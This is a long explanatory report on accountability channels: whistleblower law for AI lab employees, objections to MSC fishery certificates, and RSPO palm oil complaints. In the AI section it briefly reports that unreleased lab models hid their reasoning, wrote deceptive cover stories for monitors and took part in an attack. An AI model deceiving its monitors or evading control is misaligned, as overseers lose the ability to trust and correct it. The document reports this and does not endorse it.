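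Labs promise their employees different protections. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, gives employees an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to contact government agencies. The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let employees report violations of the policy anonymously, with reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer going to the board. Anthropic also promised in that edition that non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, would not stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. That promise was broader than a right to contact the government, but it did not permit employees to reveal confidential information. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an employee would need to check the current wording.

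A good whistleblowing policy is of little use if the company punishes critics anyway. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and urged each to establish and publicise a policy. For governance as a whole, which covers company structure as well as whistleblowing policy, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+, and failed xAI and Mistral.

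### Reporting to a regulator

If the lab does nothing, the engineer can go to the California attorney general. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law and reports it to a government agency. If the 20 tasks measured help with biological weapons, leaving out the second result could violate SB 53. The engineer could then report it with legal protection, even if an investigation later cleared the lab. According to LawAI, employees can now correct companies' statements about their safety frameworks for the first time, although only by telling the authorities.

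SB 53 gives covered employees an additional right to report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law or been hurt. Other employees keep their right to report violations. The San Francisco Public Press describes these protections too narrowly when it reports that only employees in safety roles qualify and that, in most cases, harm must already have happened.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees, but amendments in early September 2025 removed the first three groups. The loss of protection for contractors is serious because labs often hire them to test their models. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators, and its text doesn't mention former employees.

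An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the lab's decision. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. While the case continues, a judge can order the lab to stop the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order. An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state can fine the lab at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

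A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully prevent a covered employee from making these reports. Federal trade secret law also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer could safely describe the second test, but copying thousands of unrelated files would carry a much greater legal risk.

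Employees can also report a false safety claim to the SEC if it may have misled investors. Anthropic's employees have gained extra protection now that the company is publicly listed (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

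### When a false safety claim breaks no law

The engineer's position is much weaker if the false claim is legal. For example, the lab may have made the claim reasonably and in good faith before the second test, or only to its own staff about an internal model. The danger may also fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage the attack does.

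In these cases, California protects only covered employees, and only if the danger is catastrophic. An employee would have to judge whether the danger meets SB 53's threshold for casualties or damage. LawAI observes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. Few people could make that judgment about a new AI model, and employees who can't may decide it is safer to say nothing.

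The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one broke the law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes about retaliation into private arbitration. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say it is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

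Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. Both proposals were still pending in August, and neither appears to have become law since.

New York law protects private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the state's RAISE Act relies on this existing protection. But few of the employees who know the most about frontier models can use it, because the largest US labs are based in California.

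### The law in the European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects more people than California's SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers SB 53's omission of relatives important because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

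Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. An employee can instead go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous tool for such reports in November 2025.

The directive protects employees who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employees have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Within these rules, an employee may reveal confidential information that seems necessary to expose the violation. If the employer then punishes the employee, it must prove that it had another reason.

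These rights still depend on a violation, so the employee has to connect the false safety claim to one of the developer's duties under the AI Act. The directive also operates through the national laws of EU countries, so it is unclear how far it helps someone who works in San Francisco. An employee in Dublin or Paris has a much stronger case.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
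|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected violations of any law, including SB 53 | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, government agencies |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Violations of SB 53, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities |
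| New York's existing law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former employees, applicants and others | Violations of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer, the authorities and, under certain conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees; contractors under the defence amendment | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger | The employer and the federal government, including Congress |

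### Going to the press

Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law lists journalists among the people who may receive a protected report. If the engineer gave the missing test result to a reporter, the lab could fire the engineer and sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets. An employee who expresses an opinion without revealing confidential information takes less legal risk but offers less evidence. Many employees therefore speak to journalists anonymously.

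On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report by Mills based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. The sources said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Internal tests had shown that these models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought training should stop.

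The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was describing the views of a few unhappy employees. Some of the background is also public, including the fact that an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. The report is therefore good evidence of serious concern inside both companies. Neither company denied this concern in the replies Mills quotes, which also supports the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

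The report cannot show that a particular safety claim is false. Mills does not name the models that hid their reasoning, or say which tests revealed it or how many failures there were. Because she describes the two companies together, a reader cannot tell which findings came from which lab. "Many employees" could mean a majority or a small minority, and worried employees are probably more likely than satisfied ones to speak to a reporter. The sources also included people outside the companies. Nobody could check such an account against a sentence in a system card, but a legislator or regulator could use it to decide which records to request.

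### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that restricted what they could say for the rest of their lives. William Saunders, a former safety researcher, told a Senate committee that employees who refused would lose all their equity in the company. Those who signed had to "effectively not criticize the company" and could not reveal that the agreement existed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million.

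In May 2024, after press coverage, OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement clauses and said it would not take back their equity. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because much of the risky conduct they worried about was still legal.

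In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged employees from contacting regulators and required them to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding such reports. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC has not announced a penalty against OpenAI over the complaint. OpenAI had already dropped the agreements because of press coverage.

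SB 53 now bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that the law does not mention the loss of equity. A court might still treat such a loss as illegal retaliation.

### The firings of 2025 and 2026

Employees and companies usually disagree about why someone lost a job. Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he now runs an AI safety think tank. Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's chatbot Grok could promote discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). There has been no public ruling in the case. SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim left,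 so he probably has to rely on older laws.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. That uncertainty can discourage other employees from raising concerns, even if the company is telling the truth.

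The firings most relevant to safety claims came that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

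ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

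Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers shared or which rule each of them broke. The law might not help the researchers even if their account is accurate. METR is a private organisation, so SB 53 does not protect disclosures to it. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI really fired them for raising concerns with their managers.

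The dispute also affects outside evaluation, because embedded assessors depend on employees to explain records and point out problems the records omit. Employees may say less if they fear being fired for a frank answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. Their letter cannot reinstate anyone, and no independent body has published a finding on the dismissals.

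### The case for confidentiality

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A report on a failed safeguard may show criminals how to defeat it, and test records may help a competitor build a similar model. Employees may also be less willing to write down their doubts if they expect them to appear in the press. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would make unfair disclosures more likely. OpenAI defended the October firings by saying its work required "a high degree of trust".

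These reasons justify limits on what employees publish, but they are much weaker grounds for limiting reports to a regulator that can keep the details secret. They also don't justify giving a contractor who runs a safety test less protection than an employee who runs the same test. But confidential reporting requires a regulator that can understand the evidence and act on it. LawAI says that California's agencies still need specialist expertise, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Even if an employee follows every rule and reveals no secrets to the public, there may be nobody with the power to correct the claim.

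## What happens when someone objects to a fishery certificate?

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) has let outsiders formally contest its certificates since 2001. Unlike a complaint to California's attorney general, an objection that meets the MSC's rules must get an answer. Conservation groups, a government agency and commercial rivals have all used the procedure. Their objections have seldom stopped a certificate but have often changed the terms of certification.

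### How a fishery passes

A fishery hires a certification body, which sends a team of experts to score it. The MSC lists 28 performance indicators, grouped under three principles: the health of the fish stock, the fishery's effect on the environment, and the quality of its management. The fishery needs at least 60 points out of 100 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the certification body attaches a condition requiring the fishery to reach 80 on that indicator within five years.

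These rules make a refusal much harder to win than a condition. Suppose a principle has ten equally weighted indicators that average 85, and an objector gets one score cut from 80 to 65. The average falls to 83.5, so the fishery still passes, but with a new condition. The objector would have to get one score cut below 60, or more than 50 points cut in total, to stop the certificate.

Fisheries with low scores are more likely to draw objections, and objectors tend to attack the lowest-scoring indicators. These may be the fishery's real weaknesses, but objectors may also be choosing them tactically, since lowering a score from 80 to 75 creates a condition while lowering it from 95 to 90 changes very little.

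### The procedure before 2025

Anyone who had taken part in the assessment could object within 15 working days of the publication of the Final Draft Report, in which the certification body announced its decision. Objectors also had to pay a fee, which was US$15,000 for many years but had fallen to about $8,000 by the time Christian, Ainley and colleagues published *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (2013).

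The MSC then chose an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, from a list of people it retained. The adjudicator decided whether the objection had "a reasonable chance of success". If it did, the certification body replied in detail and the parties tried to reach an agreement. If they failed, the adjudicator held a hearing and could dismiss the objection, uphold it, or remand the assessment to the certification body for reconsideration.

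After a remand, the certification body could lower its scores or defend them with better reasons. The objector could comment on the response, and the adjudicator decided whether it was good enough. Even when an objection succeeded, the certification body made the final decision on the certificate, although it had to take the adjudicator's ruling into account.

Cost kept some objectors from pursuing their objections to the end. In 2009, for example, the Danish Society for Nature Conservation withdrew an objection to a mussel-dredging fishery. Many objectors declined an oral hearing to save time and money, but the fishery or the certification body could insist on one.

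### The "no reasonable certification body" test

The adjudicator did not assess the fishery again. Under the rules that Christian and colleagues reprint, an objector could win a remand by showing that a serious procedural irregularity had made the assessment unfair. The objector could instead attack a score, provided that the score mattered to the outcome and that the certification body had:

- made a mistake about an important fact
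- failed to consider important information that someone had submitted
- given a score so arbitrary or unreasonable that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision".

The last of these is a very deferential standard of review. If the evidence on seabird deaths best supports a score of 70 but the certification body gave 80, an adjudicator who would have given 70 must let the 80 stand as long as a competent certification body could have read the evidence that way. This deference is defensible because a lawyer is badly placed to overrule fishery scientists on fishery science. But it gives the certification body the benefit of every doubt, and a vaguely worded certification standard leaves more room for doubt.

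One MSC indicator, for example, requires "respect for laws". Objectors to the certification of Gulf of Alaska pollock pointed out that several court rulings had found the fishery out of compliance with national law. The MSC later explained that respect for laws "is different to compliance with laws". A certification body could use this loose reading to give a good score despite the rulings.

Objectors have had more success by showing that the certification body overlooked something. In December 2009, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), a group of conservation organisations, objected to the certification of Aker BioMarine's Antarctic krill fishery. ASOC challenged the fishery's scores on 12 of the 31 indicators then in use. According to World Fishing, the adjudicator upheld seven of the scores, finding that the certification body had not made a mistake, ignored anything important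 or acted unreasonably. He sent the other five back so that the certification body could take account of a particular piece of research. The fishery still received its certificate in 2010.

An objection could fail even when the certification body had left out relevant evidence, if that evidence arrived late. In 2009, Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected to the certification of Pacific hake, whose numbers were falling while catch limits were at historic highs. A new stock assessment had come out during the certification process and showed a greater risk of overfishing than the earlier one, but the certification body did not consider it. The adjudicator ruled that MSC procedures allowed this, and added that the new assessment would not have ruled out a certificate anyway.

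### One refusal in 19 objections

Christian and colleagues listed all 19 formal objections made from April 2001 to November 2011. Two were against the same New Zealand hoki fishery, and only one of the 19 ended in the refusal of a certificate. The 17 contested fisheries that received certificates made up 12% of the 141 certified fisheries with available data, but 35% of the certified catch.

The second figure is weak evidence that objectors went after the biggest fisheries, because it depends heavily on one of them. Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands pollock accounted for 1.2 million tonnes, more than half of the contested catch. Seven of the 17 fisheries landed less than 5,000 tonnes each.

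Most objectors were conservation groups, including Greenpeace, Oceana and several branches of WWF. Exceptions included a Danish citizen worried about mussel dredging near his home, and European tuna industry groups that opposed the certification of a skipjack fishery run by Pacific island states.

The only successful objector was Marine Scotland, a government body, which objected in July 2010 to the certification of Faroese mackerel. The mackerel stock crosses national boundaries, and the Faroe Islands had withdrawn from international talks and set their own catch limit. Marine Scotland had a government's expertise, and the central fact in its objection was on public record, advantages that few campaign groups share. Scottish boats also fished for the same mackerel, so the agency was defending its own industry as well as the stock. We can't tell from one case which of these factors mattered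 most.

Five of the 11 authors worked for organisations that had filed objections listed in the paper's table. This does little to weaken the count, because the paper names every fishery, objector and result, so anyone can check it. The authors' affiliations are a stronger reason to be cautious about their conclusion that the MSC's principles are too lenient and that adjudicators interpret them too generously. A low success rate could also mean that many of the objections were weak. Three of the 19 ended for other reasons: the expensive mussel case, a sardine case in which the objector and the fishery reached an agreement, and the Danish citizen's case, in which nobody paid the fee.

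### Changes to four in five assessments

The MSC's own count is much more favourable. Of 46 completed assessments that drew objections, the MSC says four out of five changed as a result. Two fisheries were refused certificates. Adjudicators dismissed just over 10% of objections after a hearing, with no change to the assessment, and objectors withdrew another 5%.

The page with these figures is undated, but it must have been written between September 2019, the date of a certificate it mentions, and February 2025, when the MSC replaced the procedure it describes. It covers many more cases than the 2013 paper.

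The two counts show similar refusal rates, one in 19 (5.3%) and two in 46 (4.3%). Christian and colleagues and the MSC reach opposite conclusions because they define success differently. Four-fifths of 46 is about 37, and subtracting the two refusals leaves roughly 35 fisheries that had their assessments changed and were still certified. Christian and colleagues would record each of those as "certification upheld", while the MSC counts each as an objection that made a difference.

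The MSC doesn't name the two refused fisheries. Faroese mackerel is presumably one, and the other may be Australian orange roughy. MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues decision on objections* (2021) reports that an adjudicator upheld an objection to the orange roughy fishery because Australian law lists the species as "conservation dependent". The certification body had to reconsider. The fishery was back in assessment by July 2024, when someone objected again, according to MSC's *At least one Notice of Objection has been received* (2024).

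Some objections that didn't block a certificate still led to clearly useful changes. Objectors to the Chilean austral hake fishery said its gear could trap albatrosses. The dispute ended without a hearing after the fishery accepted recommendations on collecting data and preventing deaths, including the use of snatch blocks, which pull cables under the water so that birds don't hit them. In the North Sea, a group of European conservation organisations got the brown shrimp fishery to commit to reducing its effects on habitats, protected areas and species caught by accident.

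But "a change to the assessment" could also mean a better-written justification for the same score, and the MSC does not say how many changes were of that kind. A new condition also does not guarantee that a fishery will improve. Christian and colleagues cite a 2011 study that the MSC commissioned from MRAG, one of the firms that certify fisheries under its standard. On one measure of stock health, 9% of fisheries rose from below 80 to 80 or above after certification, and 9% fell from 80 or above to below 80. MRAG attributed the falls to changes in the scoring method. The study is old and was not limited to contested fisheries, but it is a reason not to count every added condition as an improvement in the fishery.

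Objectors have therefore had about a one in 20 chance of getting a certificate refused, but a far better chance of getting more observers on the boats.

### A trade association objects to a competitor

In January 2013, a certification body recommended certifying the Russian pollock fishery in the Sea of Okhotsk. WWF and the At-sea Processors Association, which represents the US pollock fleet, both objected. Pollock from Alaska already carried the MSC label, so certifying the Russian fishery would have removed a selling point the Americans had over a large competitor.

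WWF withdrew in April, after the fishery agreed to revise the deadlines and targets in three of its conditions. The trade association went on to a hearing in London on May 31. According to MSC's *Independent Adjudicator Remands Russia Sea of Okhotsk Pollock Fishery Determination*, the adjudicator, Michael Lodge, found that the evidence on record did not adequately justify seven scores, one for the fishery's rules on limiting catches and six for its effects on the ecosystem. He also told the certification body to respond to a procedural complaint about a score it had changed between two drafts, using new information that neither the peer reviewers nor the public had been able to comment on. He dismissed three other procedural complaints and three other complaints about scores.

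The certification body had two weeks to reply. It sent the disputed evidence out for peer review and wrote fuller explanations of its scores. The trade association still thought the evidence was unreliable. In September, Lodge accepted the new explanations because, he said, the scoring "cannot be described as arbitrary or unreasonable" (MSC, *Independent Adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery*). The fishery could then be certified, almost eight months after the original recommendation.

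The case shows that, under this test, a certification body can lose on seven scores because it explained them poorly, then win on all seven by explaining them better. Because of the objection, though, the fishery had to strengthen its monitoring and observer programme, and a working group that included outside experts had to examine within a year whether the fishery's landing records were accurate.

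The adjudicator agreed with a good part of the association's arguments, despite its commercial motive. That motive also gave the association a reason to keep going once WWF had what it wanted. But a rival gains from delay even if it loses, and the Russian fleet could not use the label while the case continued.

### Challenging a certificate that a fishery already holds

An objection comes before the certification body issues or renews a certificate, so it cannot directly suspend one that is already in force. Suspensions usually follow the yearly audits or a fall in the stock. In 2019, for example, North Sea cod lost its certification after scientists found that the stock had dropped below a safe level. In late 2022, the Gulf of Maine lobster fishery had its certificate suspended after a US court ruled that the government's protection of endangered right whales was unlawful. Neither suspension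 came from the objections procedure, and the two counts of objections leave out suspensions, so they don't measure how often fisheries lose certificates they already hold.

Outsiders who object to a certified fishery must complain first to the certification body and can then go to Assurance Services International (ASI), the accreditation body. The campaign group Shark Guardian published allegations of shark finning and mistreatment of protected species such as whales in certified fisheries. Two certification firms investigated, and ASI then reviewed their work at the MSC's request. MSC's *Independent review of Slipping Through the Net report* says the investigators found the claims either not credible or impossible to verify. These findings are quite different, because an allegation about what happened on a boat at sea may be true and still be impossible to verify, especially if everyone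 on board worked for the fishery.

### The 2025 reform

On February 27, 2025, the MSC began a 12-month pilot that moved most disputes from adjudicators to ASI. An adjudicator still checks whether the objector is entitled to object. ASI's technical staff then decide which parts of the objection are eligible, investigate them and publish a report. The certification body must make any corrections that ASI requires before issuing the certificate. ASI can refer an objection to an adjudicator, but the MSC expects hearings only in exceptional circumstances.

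| Part of the challenge | Before the pilot | Under the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Anyone who took part in the assessment | The fishery, people who commented in writing or attended meetings, and anyone whose participation the certification body wrongly impaired |
| Grounds | Serious procedural errors, factual mistakes, ignored information, unreasonable scores | Errors in following the assessment process, including in the reasons for scores |
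| Evidence | The assessment record, with some room for additional information | Normally only information that the certification body received during the assessment or the life of the certificate |
| Dispute body | An independent adjudicator | Usually ASI |
| Standard of review | Could a reasonable certification body have given this score? | Did the certification body follow the process correctly? |
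| Remedy | Reconsideration by the certification body, or an upheld objection | Corrections by the certification body |
| Publicity | Published decision | Published investigation report |

The MSC said it changed the process for reasons of speed, cost and consistency with other certification schemes. The old process could take up to nine months, and the MSC said the new one would probably take two to three. It also expected objectors to save money because they would no longer have to travel to hearings or feel they needed lawyers. An objector whose case ASI accepts must still pay a fee, but the MSC can waive it in exceptional circumstances.

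The new rules also exclude complaints about the standard itself. The MSC (2025) says that objections should concern the "procedural performance" of the certification body, and that anyone who thinks the standard is too weak should say so when the MSC next revises it. This is sensible, since an adjudicator in one case should not rewrite rules that apply to hundreds of fisheries. But it also excludes half of the complaint that Christian and colleagues made. An objector can still argue that a certification body misapplied the standard by scoring a fishery too generously, but not that the MSC's principles are too lenient.

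As evidence that ASI could do the job, the MSC reports that ASI analysed 50 earlier objections and reached over 95% alignment with the adjudicators' decisions. The MSC doesn't define "alignment", so it is unclear how impressive this is. If it means agreement on whether the fishery was certified, the figure is almost worthless, because someone who guessed "certified" every time would have been right in 44 of the MSC's 46 contested assessments, or 96%. If it means agreement on each separate complaint within an objection, the result is much stronger. ASI also graded its own results. Whether it is independent enough for the role is a separate question.

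The MSC developed the changes with a working group that included conservation organisations as well as the fishing industry. The On The Hook campaign had called for more in 2023, when it published the results of a year-long review of the MSC based on 69 consultation responses and four expert discussions. According to Perishable News' *New Report Released by On The Hook Details Sector-Wide Concerns* (2023), the campaign wanted easier access to the objections process, an end to financial conflicts of interest in certification, and somebody other than the certification body to make the final decision. The pilot may have improved access by reducing the need for lawyers, but it left the final decision with the certification body.

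The 12 months ended in February 2026. The MSC does not appear to have published the result of its review, and it was still sending new objections through ASI in March.

### Krill again, under the new rules

One of those objections again concerned the Antarctic krill fishery. In February 2026, the certification body LRQA recommended renewing the fishery's certificate. ASOC objected on March 2, as did WWF-UK. Claire Christian, lead author on the 2013 paper, is now ASOC's executive director.

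In ASOC's *Antarctic Coalition Objects to MSC Certification of Antarctic Krill Fishery* (2026), the coalition said it expected an "independent legal adjudication process". An adjudicator reviewed the objections first, but ASI carried out the investigation. Ohlemeier (2026) reports in *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine’s Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC*, a release from the company that sells the krill products, that ASI published its final report on November 6 and concluded that the fishery could be certified. The report came just over eight months after ASOC filed its objection, while the MSC had described two to three months as likely. This is only one case, and a complicated one with two objectors, but it took about as long as the pollock dispute had under the old rules.

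Again, the fishery received a five-year certificate. El Tambor.es' *La pesquería de kril antártico vuelve a obtener el sello de sostenibilidad* reports that ASOC's objection led to two new conditions. The MSC could count this among the assessments that objections have changed, but ASOC maintains that the fishery should not have been certified.

The procedure suited one objector better than the other because they wanted different things. Christian told SeafoodSource (*Aker, NGO coalition to continue research collaboration despite split opinions*) that ASOC's dispute was with "how the certifier characterized the information", which ASI can investigate. An objection to a certificate could not have achieved what WWF-UK was calling for, a moratorium on krill fishing until the international body that manages it agreed on more cautious rules.

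ASOC also argues that the decision rests on outdated information. It is concerned that pressure on the krill, and on the penguins and whales that eat them, has grown since the assessors collected their evidence. Mongabay's *Antarctic krill fishery receives sustainability certification despite concerns* (2026) reports that the fishery closed early in 2025 and 2026 because boats had caught the annual limit of 620,000 tonnes. A supporter of the certificate could reply that the early closures show that managers enforce the limit. Ohlemeier says that the limit is only about 1% of the estimated krill in the area and that scientific observers are on every fishing trip.

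The second closure came in August 2026, five months after the deadline for objections, so ASOC could not have used it. Similarly, the hake objectors could not make the certification body consider a stock assessment that came out partway through the process. Until the krill certificate expires in 2031, outsiders with evidence from after the deadline will have to rely on the yearly audits or make a separate complaint.

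## What happens when someone complains about a palm oil company?

Complaints to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) are mostly about what a company has done, such as planting on land that a village claims, whereas an outsider who objects to a fishery certificate is contesting a certification body's decision. The RSPO's members include growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. Anyone can complain about a member company at any time, and a panel can expel the company or order it to put things right. The RSPO began taking complaints in 2009, and its panels have since ruled against subsidiaries of some of the largest companies in the industry, but villagers have rarely received what they were promised in those rulings.

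### From complaint to monitoring

A complaint goes first to the Secretariat, the RSPO's permanent staff. Under the procedure in RSPO (2018), the complainant fills in a form, describes the events in order and supplies evidence, such as maps or photographs. The Secretariat usually has 30 working days to decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach of the RSPO's rules. It can also reject a complaint if it is incomplete or if the complainant hasn't answered the Secretariat's questions.

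If the Secretariat accepts the complaint, it asks the company to respond within 14 working days. It also appoints a panel of three or five people from RSPO member organisations. Panel members are unpaid, usually anonymous, and must declare that they have no relationship with either side that would bias them. They can hire investigators, visit the plantation and order the company to stop clearing land while the case continues. The panel must decide within 60 working days of closing its investigation, but the investigation has no fixed time limit.

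A panel that finds a breach can warn the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or terminate its membership. Either side then has 60 working days to appeal. Researchers sometimes call the first ruling an interim decision, but it normally takes effect even if someone appeals. An appeals panel can consider new evidence and replace the first decision with its own, whereas the MSC's adjudicators could not change a fishery's score themselves.

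At any stage, the two sides can negotiate directly or, if both agree, use a mediator through the RSPO's Dispute Settlement Facility. In October 2024, for example, an Indonesian village head complained that a subsidiary of Musim Mas had cut down oil palms and driven insects into the villagers' coconut trees. According to Musim Mas, the two sides settled in November 2025, after the Secretariat confirmed with the village head that he agreed, and in January 2026 the panel issued a decision reflecting the settlement.

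When a panel orders corrective action, the company has to send the Secretariat regular progress reports. The RSPO was reviewing the whole procedure in 2025, when The Remedy Project published its *Complaints and Appeals Procedures (CAP) 2017 Recommendations Report*.

### Eleven complaints from 64 conflicts

Most villages in conflict with an RSPO member never complain to the RSPO. *Unequal access to justice* (Afrizal, Hospes and colleagues, 2022) documented 150 conflicts between villages and palm oil companies in four Indonesian provinces, chosen largely at random from a list of more than 500. In 64 of them, the company was an RSPO member. Of those 64 communities, 17 tried to complain, and 11 of them managed to register a complaint.

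The other 47 may have had good reasons not to try. Villagers across the 150 conflicts usually asked local politicians or officials to mediate (109 cases) and sometimes went to court (40 cases). They tended to consider the RSPO late, after protests and negotiations had failed. Six of the 17 communities that wanted to complain could not meet the RSPO procedure's requirements, which is stronger evidence that the procedure is hard to use.

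The researchers also examined all 85 Indonesian complaints in the RSPO's public database from 2009 to 2020.

| Who filed the complaint | Cases |
|---|---|
| NGO | 43 |
| Labour or farmers' union | 9 |
| Complainant who asked for confidentiality | 8 |
| Individual villager | 6 |
| Labour or farmers' union with an NGO | 6 |
| Community representative with an NGO | 5 |
| Community representative | 4 |
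| RSPO Secretariat | 4 |

NGOs filed 54 of the 85 cases, alone or jointly. Individual villagers and community representatives filed only ten without an NGO. NGOs know the RSPO's rules and can cite them in a complaint, but a village without such help is at a serious disadvantage.

### How the Indonesian complaints ended

Twenty of the 85 complaints were still open when the researchers stopped counting in November 2020. They sorted the other 65 by whom the outcome favoured.

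| Favoured | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complainants (18) | The company addressed the grievance after the panel's order | 12 |
| | The company was still carrying out the order | 2 |
| | The company lost its membership | 4 |
| Companies (34) | The RSPO dismissed the complaint | 26 |
| | The complainants withdrew | 3 |
| | The company passed to an owner outside the RSPO | 3 |
| | The company resigned from the RSPO | 2 |
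| Both (13) | The two sides reached an agreement | 13 |

Under these categories, an expulsion is a win for the complainants and a resignation is a win for the company. Either can leave a village that wants its land back in the same position, because the RSPO loses its power over the company in both cases. Only 27 of the 65 outcomes (14 orders and 13 agreements) could have directly given complainants what they asked for.

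Even those 27 depended on the company doing what it had promised. The RSPO generally monitored companies for only six months and relied on the companies' own reports. Villagers in Biru Maju said the company PT BAS had taken their land without consent. In April 2016, the village head agreed the company could keep the land if it gave the villagers plots of oil palm elsewhere. The panel closed the case. But the promised plots were in an area the government classed as forest, so nobody could legally plant there without a permit from the forestry ministry. Five years later, the villagers still had no plots, although the RSPO's database recorded an agreement.

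The 26 dismissals also need some explanation:

- in nine cases, the complainants didn't appeal against a first ruling
- in six, they didn't respond to a request from the Secretariat
- in six, the panel found no breach of the RSPO's rules
- in one, the complaint was outside the RSPO's jurisdiction
- in four, the reason was different or unknown.

The panel had already ruled against the complainants in the nine cases where they failed to appeal, so these were not simply missed deadlines. Afrizal and colleagues found that before those rulings, the Secretariat asked companies to answer the villagers' evidence but did not ask villagers to answer the companies'. The 2018 rules require the Secretariat to send both sides the full case record, but only after the panel has closed its investigation.

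In July 2016, for example, the community of Desa Kapuk complained that a company had not paid for 78 hectares of land. The company replied that it had paid the community collectively in 2006 and 2007, and the panel accepted this. But the money had gone to one or two local leaders, and nothing guaranteed that they had shared it with the landowners. The villagers could have raised this in an appeal but did not file one.

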